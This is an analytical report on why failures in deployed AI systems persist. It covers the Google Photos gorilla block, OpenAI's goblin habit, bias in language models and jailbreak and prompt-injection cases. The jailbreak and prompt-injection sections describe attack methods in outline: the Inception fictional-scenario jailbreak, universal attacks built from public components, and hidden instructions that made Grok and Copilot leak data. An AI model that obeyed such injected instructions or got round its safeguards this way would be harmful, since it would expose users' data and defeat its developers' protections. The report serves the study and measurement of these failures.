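# Why publicly documented failures in deployed AI systems persist for years

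## What counts as a persistent failure, and how persistence is measured

AI systems in wide public use fail in ways their developers did not intend. Chatbots present false statements as fact, image software makes mistakes about people with darker skin, and users find inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Journalists, researchers and customers have documented many of these failures, and some remain years later. A failure's persistence is the time from its first public report to the last test that still detects it. Long persistence is a nuisance for customers, and it also raises the larger question of whether companies that struggle with faults everyone can see could correct more serious ones.

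In a well-known case, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". This was a couple of months after the app came out in May 2015. Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. Eight years later, New York Times reporters used the app to search a collection of 44 images (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). It found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the collection had pictures of them all. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm."

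Whether the failure lasted eight years depends on whether one counts the failure instance or the failure family. A failure instance is one specific faulty behaviour, here labelling a photo of a Black person "gorilla", which Google ended in 2015. A failure family is the class of faults that share a cause. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images had included too few photos of Black people, so the software confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. Similar faults can appear wherever a company trains on similar data, and one apparently did years later, when Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google corrected that fault before customers had the feature.

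A fix is any change meant to stop a failure. Blocking a word is a workaround, meaning a fix that does not address the cause. Workarounds disable useful functions, such as searching zoo pictures for monkeys, and they also remove evidence of whether the fault remains. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated to the newspaper that Google could by then tell primates from people and did not want the risk. Outsiders cannot check, because the app never shows how it classifies these pictures. The eight years therefore measure how long the workaround has been in place, and it is unknown how long the underlying fault lasted.

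### What a fix changes in a chatbot

A company can remove a label from a photo app's list, but a chatbot has no such list, and its developer can intervene at several stages. The main training run adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. Safety training then teaches it to refuse or avoid certain outputs. Once the product is released, the company gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, which the user usually does not see. Separate models called safety classifiers check inputs and outputs and block some of them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage.

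Retraining changes the model's weights and can address the cause of a failure, but it helps only the retrained versions. Adding an instruction takes minutes but doesn't change the weights. A classifier doesn't change them either, and it blocks only what it recognises. Withdrawing a feature removes the place where the failure appeared.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that went through most of these. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the scoring system had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had also spread to conversations that never used it. In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality,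 and mentions fell. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and the habit returned in that model. OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction against mentioning goblins in Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction also forbids mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back, which makes sense only if the habit is still in the weights. The fault therefore lasted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI understood it, wanted it gone and had no commercial reason to keep it. One reason is that OpenAI diagnosed the fault after the next model's training had begun.

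Persistence is also harder to measure because companies sell several dated versions of a model at once, and fixing the newest doesn't fix the others. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that nothing changed for outside developers who build on the company's models. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o remains available to those developers until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published retirement schedule. A fault specific to that model could therefore disappear from ChatGPT but remain in other companies' products for another eleven months.

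### Why "fixed" is hard to establish

Ordinary software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A chatbot chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can get a good answer one day and a bad one the next, even if the system hasn't changed. A fault in such a system therefore has a rate, which is the share of responses in which it appears.

If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in a thousand attempts is 99.996%. If the developer cuts the rate tenfold, to 0.1%, that chance is still 63%, and a popular chatbot gets through a thousand attempts very quickly.

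After *n* clean retests, a tester can rule out only failure rates above some limit. The usual convention is to reject any rate *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean retests in a row | Failure rates they rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | above about 45% |
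| 20 | above about 14% |
| 300 | above about 1% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |

A fault that occurs once in a hundred attempts will go undetected in twenty retests about 82% of the time. A company can therefore announce a fix in good faith after twenty clean retests, and a user can post a new example of the fault the same day.

Experiments on small open models show that short tests miss many failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 risky prompts through the model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and 4,923 of them produced no failure. In a separate run of 150 attempts per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 (16%) failed at least once. The overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five attempts per prompt were enough to measure the model's average failure rate but far too few to show that any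 single prompt was safe. The count of 790 may be somewhat high, because an automated grader marked the responses and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample. Over 150 attempts, even rare grading errors will cause some prompts that never failed to be counted as failures.

Turning down a model's randomness only partly stabilizes test results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small models under 20 combinations of randomness setting and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not get the same decision (refuse, partly comply or comply) every time. At the least random setting, 5% to 12% still varied, partly because the grader was inconsistent. Outside testers are also losing access to the randomness setting. Anthropic dropped it from the October 2026 version of its developer interface, according to the company's *Model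 deprecations*.

A single retest is therefore easy to overinterpret. In a small manual check reported in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign that the company made unannounced changes. That may be right, but an unchanged model with a moderate failure rate could easily produce the same results.

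One bad output, correctly graded, is enough to show that a fault survives, but no number of good outputs can prove it is gone. Any history of retests will therefore lean towards "still there", so to interpret it fairly, readers need to consider how often the fault appeared as well as whether it did.

### What the record leaves out

Collections of famous old failures also overstate how often faults persist. A fault that a developer repairs in a week rarely gets a second article, while reporters return to the ones that last. Suppose the public learns of ten new faults each month, developers repair nine within the month, and the tenth lasts five years. After five years, a tester would find 60 long-lived faults and at most nine short-lived ones still unrepaired. Long-lived faults would make up almost nine in ten of the faults the tester found, but only one in ten of all those reported.

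Other faults never enter the record. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* says that someone who finds a flaw usually either emails the developer privately, and nobody hears of it again, or denounces it on social media. A privately reported flaw has no public date from which to measure its persistence, whether the developer fixed it at once or ignored it. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases, depends on press coverage, and Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that it over-represents incidents that attract attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases of this type are skewed towards large, English-speaking companies.

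Retests seldom repeat the original test. When a company retires a model, requests to it fail. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers then lose access for comparative studies, though it is preserving the weights and hopes to reopen old models some day. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. Someone who wants to know whether a fault from 2025 survives must often try a new model, usually with new prompts, which tests the model family rather than the original model. If the fault is gone, the retest cannot show whether the fix worked or the new model never had the problem.

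*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a study of rules for coding agents, uses a better design. It replayed five past failures with and without their fixes, and also ran two of them on older models to separate the effect of the fix from that of the model upgrade. But the older models got only three runs per condition, and three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 63%.

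There appears to be no systematic public dataset of how long AI failures persist. Such a dataset would need the date each fault was reported, the date it was fixed and the results of a series of retests. Conventional software security has at least the report and fix dates. *SoK* (2026) used 1,417 dated advisories from a single programme to calculate how long vendors take to fix faults.

AI incident databases come closest to measuring persistence, but they count individual events. The AI Incident Database lists the 2023 finding about photo apps as *Incident 587*, separately from the 2015 mislabelling, so one fault's history is split across two entries. The OECD's monitor groups news articles in four-day windows and, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), probably splits single incidents into several. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska,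 Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from three such collections to classify organisations' responses as reported in the press, but they did not check whether the responses were carried out or whether the failures recurred. Companies themselves add little to the record. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found an official response for only 5.8% of new incidents since the AI Incident Database began tagging such responses.

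The structure of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) would suit measuring persistence. It has one kind of record for a failure mode and another for each example of it, which is close to the distinction between family and instance. But AVID has stopped adding failure modes because, according to AVID, the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. The *AI Regression Database* comes closest to measuring persistence, though it covers only AI coding tools. By its own description, the project retests known faults every week and tracks how often they recur.

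Some related figures look like persistence rates but don't measure how long publicly reported failures last. The security-testing firm Cobalt found that its clients resolved about 21% of the serious flaws that tests found in their generative AI systems, according to SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), but this figure doesn't include how long the flaws lasted. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorted models' errors into clusters and counted 16 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for GPT-5.2, which is good evidence that whole families of errors can shrink or disappear. But the clusters come from an automated search and have no dates of public report.

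The remaining evidence is a set of dated cases. These can show the minimum time a failure lasted and under what conditions, but not what share of AI failures last or how long they typically do.

Four columns are enough to compare the cases on jailbreaks, bias and fabricated facts:

- *First public report* is the earliest dated publication of the failure. The developer may have known sooner.
- *Fix announced* is the date on which the company said that it had changed something, with the kind of change where the company disclosed it.
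- *Latest test* is the most recent dated attempt to reproduce the failure, and the model version involved. If that test still found the failure, the gap between it and the first report is a minimum, since the fault may have outlived the test.
- *Status* has two parts, one for the instance and one for the family, because they so often differ. Each can be still found, not found in the latest test, blocked by a workaround, or unknown.

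On the newspaper's evidence, the Google Photos entry would read 2015, 2015 and 2023, with the instance blocked and the family unknown.

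## How long jailbreaks and prompt injection have lasted

Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and they are about as old as public chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon posted prompts on blogs and social media that got around its refusals. Volunteers then collected these prompts from Twitter, Reddit and Discord as a test set for models, according to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Companies have therefore known about jailbreaks for about four years. It is harder to find out how long a single jailbreak lasts after the model's developer learns of it, because few jailbreaks have a dated report, an announced fix and a later retest.

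### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

The jailbreak called "Inception" has all three. It relies on a fictional scenario, and almost the same wording worked on chatbots from eight companies, including ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. David Kuzsmar, who discovered it, reported it to the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the repair of security flaws. According to its public note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for its chatbot Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days' warning and X 17. Telling the developer first and publishing after an agreed time for repair is called coordinated disclosure.

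According to the note, various vendors had by then sent statements and changed their services "to prevent the jailbreak", but it doesn't identify them or describe the changes. It reproduces only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem a "traditional jailbreak attack", not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek's product among those affected by Inception but gives the company's status as "Not Affected". The status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X is "Unknown". Readers in April 2025 could not have told from the note whether any particular chatbot was safe from Inception.

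On 5 December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported that Inception worked on Claude. According to its article *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher had told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on its chatbot, and the company had marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. He also said that Anthropic had not answered his reports, so "resolved" is its only known response.

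This is almost certainly the jailbreak in the 2025 note. It has the same name, and iGuRu.gr mentions that the researcher had worked with staff of the same coordination centre on an account of seven jailbreaks in July 2026. *IEEE Spectrum* published that account. AInauten News' summary, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), names the researcher as Dave Kuszmar, evidently the same man with his surname spelled differently.

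Inception therefore lasted about 19 months after publication, and about 21 months after Anthropic first heard of it. The retest presumably used a newer model than the original report did, since by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had retired even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the note. The dates fit two explanations. Anthropic may have blocked the prompts on its older models without the block carrying over to newer ones, which would make this a regression, meaning something that worked before a change and fails after it. Or the fix may only have made the failure rarer, and Anthropic ran too few retests to catch it. In either case, Anthropic had no lasting block on the exact wording, which is about the simplest fix available.

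The evidence for the retest is thin, however. It comes from the man who discovered the jailbreak, and it is unclear how many attempts he needed. Inception may also have been a low priority, because the coordination centre rated both jailbreaks in its note as "of low severity on their own".

### Seven months on Reddit

Inception was first reported privately, but other jailbreaks are public from the first day. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) tested a method that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. Many of the leading models they tried, including commercial ones, were still vulnerable to it. They then developed the method into a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, and it got past the safeguards of nearly all the models they tested.

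The paper doesn't name those models or give success rates or the number of attempts, so it can't show which companies did better or how often the method worked. Ben-Gurion University quotes Fire as saying that "every model we tested" gave illicit answers, a stronger claim than the paper's "nearly all". The study is nevertheless good evidence that a widely seen jailbreak still worked on several products after seven months.

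The team reported the universal version to several companies. Some never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Landymore concluded in the headline of a news article on the study, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, that the companies "Don't Care". But silence alone doesn't show indifference, since a company can fix a flaw without answering the email. The seven months on Reddit are stronger evidence, because the companies could have learned of that method without an email.

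Fire and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot change their copies. A jailbreak that works on those copies will work for as long as anyone keeps one, even if the developer fixes the flaw in later versions.

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that every consumer chatbot it tested was susceptible to jailbreaks. The team had expected these products to have strong protections beyond those of the models inside them.

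### Old jailbreaks on new models

Running a whole collection of jailbreaks on each new model is a better test of persistence than retesting single ones, which can't show what share survive. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks, does this on release day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 jailbreaks in the collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. On these figures, more than nine in ten of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 had stopped working two models later.

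The true fall is probably smaller. The figure of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, under a US export-control directive, before 0DIN had finished testing it. The collection may also make older models look worse than they were. People find jailbreaks by attacking the models available at the time, so a collection will contain many that suit old models and few adapted to new ones. Hall doesn't give the size of the collection, so the counts can't be turned into rates. 0DIN sells a scanner for such flaws, which would give it a reason to report more surviving jailbreaks rather than fewer.

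The research organisation FAR.AI dealt with the problem of adaptation by writing new jailbreaks from old ideas. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) gathered 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts combined them into another 500. In July 2026 they tried the attacks on four leading models, using requests for help in five areas: cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

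| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the expert attacks worked on Grok 4.5, although their ingredients were mostly public. Timm and colleagues reworded the published prompts because they expected companies to have blocked the exact versions in wide circulation, while the underlying technique would still work. They did not measure whether this was true. 0DIN's falling counts fit the idea that exact versions get blocked, and the results for Grok and Gemini fit the idea that the technique still works. Inception is an exception because its exact wording kept working.

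Blocking exact prompts achieves so little because the 67 components can form more than 100 million distinct attacks. Of the random sample, 6.3% worked universally on Grok 4.5. If the sample was representative, more than six million of the possible attacks would work, too many for a company to block one by one as they appear.

A company can do better by protecting a whole subject. Timm and colleagues found ten expert attacks that worked universally for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none on the later Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number was about the same or higher. They also found that random attacks on Grok and Gemini nearly always did well in the same areas as expert attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The weak points therefore seem to depend more on the model and subject than on the wording of the attack.

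This may also explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, while 91 of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's collection worked on it. FAR.AI tested only weapons and cyberattacks and required a success rate above 75%, so a jailbreak that occasionally gets a model to give out a drug recipe could count for 0DIN but not for FAR.AI. Inception may have kept working on Claude because a model can be well defended on the most dangerous subjects and still be vulnerable to old jailbreaks on others. The talk *State of Jailbreaks*, on FAR.AI's website, likewise attributes the large gains to companies' targeted investment, but notes that all models remain vulnerable.

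### Prompt injection since 2022

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Most systems built on language models could then only produce text, so the usual result was an embarrassing reply. Assistants now read web pages and email and act in their users' accounts, so attackers can use the same fault to steal data.

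Two such cases became public in one week of August 2026. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reported on 20 August that a researcher at the security firm Adversa had found a way to make Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. Grok's developer had known of the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data at the time of the report. Earlier that week, a similar attack had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

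The Grok leak lasted between seven and eleven weeks after the private report, depending on when in June the report was made. The leak became public only in August, so it had not yet persisted for long as a publicly known failure, although the family of failures it belongs to was almost four years old by then.

Prompt injection has become harder over that time. The International AI Safety Report plots its success rate against the models' release dates and finds that newer models resist more attacks, but that the rate stays high when an attacker can try repeatedly. An attack that works 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance is higher for an attacker who learns from each failure and lower for one who repeats a method that the model reliably resists. But an attacker needs only one success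 and can often automate the attempts.

New features also make new kinds of attack possible. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in an August review of a paper, Willison (2026) described a form of prompt injection that exploits this. Models are much more likely to follow an instruction if it appears in text they process as their own earlier reasoning. Chatbots in 2022 kept no such record, so nobody could have reported this variant then, and developers would still have faced it even if they had fixed every instance known at the time.

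### Failures that have disappeared

The same paper describes the clearest repair among these cases. Companies keep their models' raw reasoning private and send it to outside developers only in encrypted form. Researchers found a way to recover the text and told the companies. According to the passage that Willison quotes, all of them acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. The fault lay partly in how the companies had set up the encryption, which they can change on their own servers without retraining a model. That may be why this repair worked so much better than the attempts to stop Inception. However, the retest came soon after the fix and covered only the original attacks.

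Nobody outside the companies seems able to tell whether another family of jailbreaks has been fixed. In 2023 researchers published a way to generate jailbreaks automatically, and the results carried over from one model to another. Three years later, Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with that class of attack. He pointed to the company's newer safety classifiers as relevant work and noted its statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. FAR.AI's tests don't settle the question because they exclude methods that, like the 2023 one, search for a working prompt by trial and error on the target model.

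FAR.AI's result for Claude and GPT comes closest to showing that a whole family of jailbreaks has stopped working. None of its 1,500 attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor on their predecessors Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even though the ingredients had circulated publicly. The result covers only fixed attacks on five subjects. In addition, a thousand random attacks without a success rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 0.3%, so up to about 300,000 of 100 million combinations could still work. The same ingredients also produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini in the same month, so how long this family lasts depends heavily on which company's model is tested.

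The table sets out the cases in the four columns described earlier, after a first column that names each one.

| Case | First public report | Fix announced | Latest test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception on Claude | 25 April 2025 | April 2025, by unnamed vendors; Anthropic marked it "resolved"; kind of change undisclosed | Late 2026, reported on 5 December | Instance: still found. Family: still found |
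| Reddit jailbreak retested by Fire and colleagues | About October 2024 or earlier | None known | By May 2025, unnamed leading models | Instance: still found on many models. Family: still found |
| Public jailbreak techniques for weapons and cyberattacks, on Grok and Gemini | From late 2022 onwards | None known for the family | July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Instances: unknown. Family: still found |
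| The same techniques on Claude and GPT | From late 2022 onwards | None known for the family | July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Instances: unknown. Family: not found in the latest test |
| Data leak from Grok by prompt injection | August 2026 (private report in June); family named in September 2022 | None known | August 2026 | Instance: still found. Family: still found |
| Recovery of encrypted reasoning | By August 2026 | Undated; companies acknowledged the report | By August 2026 | Instance: not found in the latest test. Family: unknown |

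## How long bias cases have lasted

People have to look for a jailbreak, but biased outputs reach users who make ordinary requests. Bias is also harder to date, because a single output rarely reveals it. Testers usually change one detail of a request, such as a name or a religion, and compare many outputs. The Google Photos case is unusual because a single label revealed the bias.

### Google Photos since 2015

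Jacky Alciné posted his complaint on 28 June 2015. A senior Google engineer replied about two hours later and asked to examine his data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Google blocked the label and said it was also "working on longer-term fixes".

More than two years later, Google Photos still had no "gorilla" label. WIRED searched a collection of 40,000 images for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, but "baboon", "gibbon" and "orangutan" worked well. Google confirmed the block and said image labelling was "nowhere near perfect".

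When The New York Times tested the app in May 2023, the block had apparently grown to include baboons and orangutans, and lemurs were the only primates the app could find. Apple's photo app had the same gap. Google had earlier said the technology was immature, but now said the labels were not worth the risk. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, told the newspaper that she had supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while".

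Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (2026) reported that some users complained that Ask Photos, the app's newer search feature, often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The cause could be the old block or just a poor search tool. Google still seems to block words in the app. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that a user got no results for "cannabis" but found the pictures by searching for "hemp".

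Removing a label stops the insult but doesn't fix the recognition fault, which occurs before the software chooses a label. An image classifier first converts a photo into numbers that summarise its contents. It then uses those numbers to score each label on its list, and the app displays the labels that score highest. If the training images include few Black people, the numbers for a photo of a Black person can end up too close to those for a gorilla. Deleting "gorilla" from the list doesn't change those numbers, so the app can still make the same mistake with another label, such as "animal".

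Correcting the numbers themselves takes retraining on better data, and Google told the newspaper in 2023 that it had diversified its image collections. Some evidence suggests its software had improved. When reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web from a photo, it gave no name but displayed pictures of other gorillas. This shows that the software could recognise a gorilla, but not that it had stopped mistaking people for gorillas.

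### Face analysis before and after an audit

Software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's had a related weakness, which researchers measured before and after the companies made changes. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. About 80% and 86% of the people in two widely used collections of test photos were lighter-skinned, so a product could score well on them and still do badly on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They graded each person's skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use and calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men.

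Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* in August 2018, about six months after the first results came out. All three companies had released new versions by then. The second audit added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 |
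|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit, *Gender Shades*, made one of the fastest documented repairs of an AI bias, although IBM's product still got about one in six darker-skinned women wrong. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates in the same range as the other three companies' original rates. Both could have read *Gender Shades*, so public knowledge of the fault was evidently not enough to get their products fixed. This fits the idea that companies respond when a critic names them.

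The comparison can't prove it, though. The first audit didn't test Amazon's or Kairos's products, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies may already have had better versions on the way. The sample was also only five companies, and the ones named in the first audit weren't chosen at random. Both audits used the same photos, so a company could have tuned its product to them and reduced its errors less on other faces. A stronger test would have measured all five products at the start, named some of the companies at random and used new photos in the second round.

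### Anti-Muslim completions in GPT models

Bias has been harder to remove from language models, which have no label list to edit and no single right answer to score. OpenAI mentioned that GPT-3 and its predecessor associated Muslims with violence. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) measured how strongly GPT-3 did so by having it continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. In 66 cases, the continuation contained words such as "shooting" or "killing". When "Christians" replaced "Muslims", about 15% did. The stories varied in weapon and setting, so the model wasn't repeating a few memorised headlines.

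Abid and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by putting a flattering sentence about Muslims before the prompt. The six most effective adjectives, among them "hard-working", cut the share of violent stories to 20%, still above the rate for Christians. The added sentences also influenced what the stories were about. After "Muslims are luxurious", the model often wrote about money.

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to reduce toxic and biased output, producing InstructGPT. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the experiment on InstructGPT in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*. Only about 3% of the continuations about Muslims now described the character committing a violent crime, and none of those about Christians or Hindus did.

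Part of this fall comes from a stricter definition of violence. In 27% of the violent texts that Hemmatian and Varshney collected, the character in the prompt was not the perpetrator, and in another 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same shares applied to the 2021 results, the original 66% would drop to about 38%, and the fall to 3% would still be a large improvement.

The improvement depended heavily on the word "Muslim". When Hemmatian and Varshney replaced it with invented but typical Muslim names, 18 continuations were violent, compared with 8 for Christian names and 4 for Hindu ones. If each religion had a third of the 480 prompts, the rate for Muslim names was about 11%, roughly four times the rate for the word itself. OpenAI's training had mostly taught the model to be careful with the group's name, and the model still associated Muslims with violence, much as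 Google's block had not fixed the confusion between photos.

Even the improvement for the word "Muslim" was partly lost within about a year of the fix. A retest in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that when a prompt named the religion, ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's. The rate for personal names had hardly changed. The retest doesn't show what caused the regression, since ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT in more than one way.

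That seems to be the latest well-documented test of these prompts, so their effect on the models of late 2026 is unknown. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that general bias tests now often include religion, partly because of these findings. Developers can therefore routinely notice the cruder forms of bias, but users still complain of unequal treatment. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users accused Google's Gemini of bias in its treatment of a Frenchman and an Algerian. Such complaints provide no error rate to compare with the earlier ones.

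### Prejudice triggered by dialect

The difference between naming a group and hinting at it is even clearer for race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from research on human prejudice. They paired tweets in African American English with tweets in Standard American English that had the same meaning, so any difference in a model's response within a pair must come from the dialect. They then measured which adjectives the model would use for the writer of each tweet.

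When the prompts mentioned race openly, the models described African Americans in fairly favourable terms. When only the dialect hinted at race, most chose adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s (summarised in Abdullah and Orji, 2026, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*). *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the gap between open and hidden prejudice was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI trained both on human feedback, which made them more polite about race but didn't remove the prejudice.

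Training on human feedback may even reinforce dialect bias. Developers commonly steer this training with a reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English, and that their scores matched human preferences about 4% less often for those texts. The dialect is also scarce in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* puts its share at between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major collections, a shortage similar to the one behind the Google Photos fault.

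Two studies from 2026 found the bias in newer models than those in the original experiment. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits. All three rated African American English as less articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Their ratings for determination showed almost no difference. The bias generally grew when the models were given both tweets together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by about half.

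Kondapally and colleagues also report a conflict with the 2024 findings. Hofmann's team had found that openly mentioning race brought out favourable descriptions, but in the side-by-side test, telling GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 which dialect each tweet was in made their bias worse. This may be because a model can learn to be polite about a named group of people without learning to be polite about a way of writing. However, when the models rated one tweet at a time, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three.

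Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on housing. They presented 260 sentences as the words of a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate and measured how likely each model was to continue with adjectives such as "shady" or "reliable". All ten models linked negative words more strongly with African American English than with Standard American English for a possible roommate, and nine did for a neighbour. On average, the negative words were about 24% more likely for a neighbour and 22% for a roommate, but only 3% for a tenant.

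These effects are small compared with the variation between sentences, and only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details such as a favourite colour. African American English also made both words in some pairs of opposites more likely, such as "dirty" and "clean", so part of the effect may come from the models' unfamiliarity with the dialect. The experiment measured word probabilities, which may not predict the decisions of a model used to screen tenants.

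Unlike with the other dialects, the models were less likely to attach negative words to Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety taught in Nigerian schools, than to the American standard. Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models penalise its speakers in the roles of neighbour and roommate, but their averages show fewer negative words in all three roles. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may not represent how Nigerians write.

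### Hiring tests that point in opposite directions

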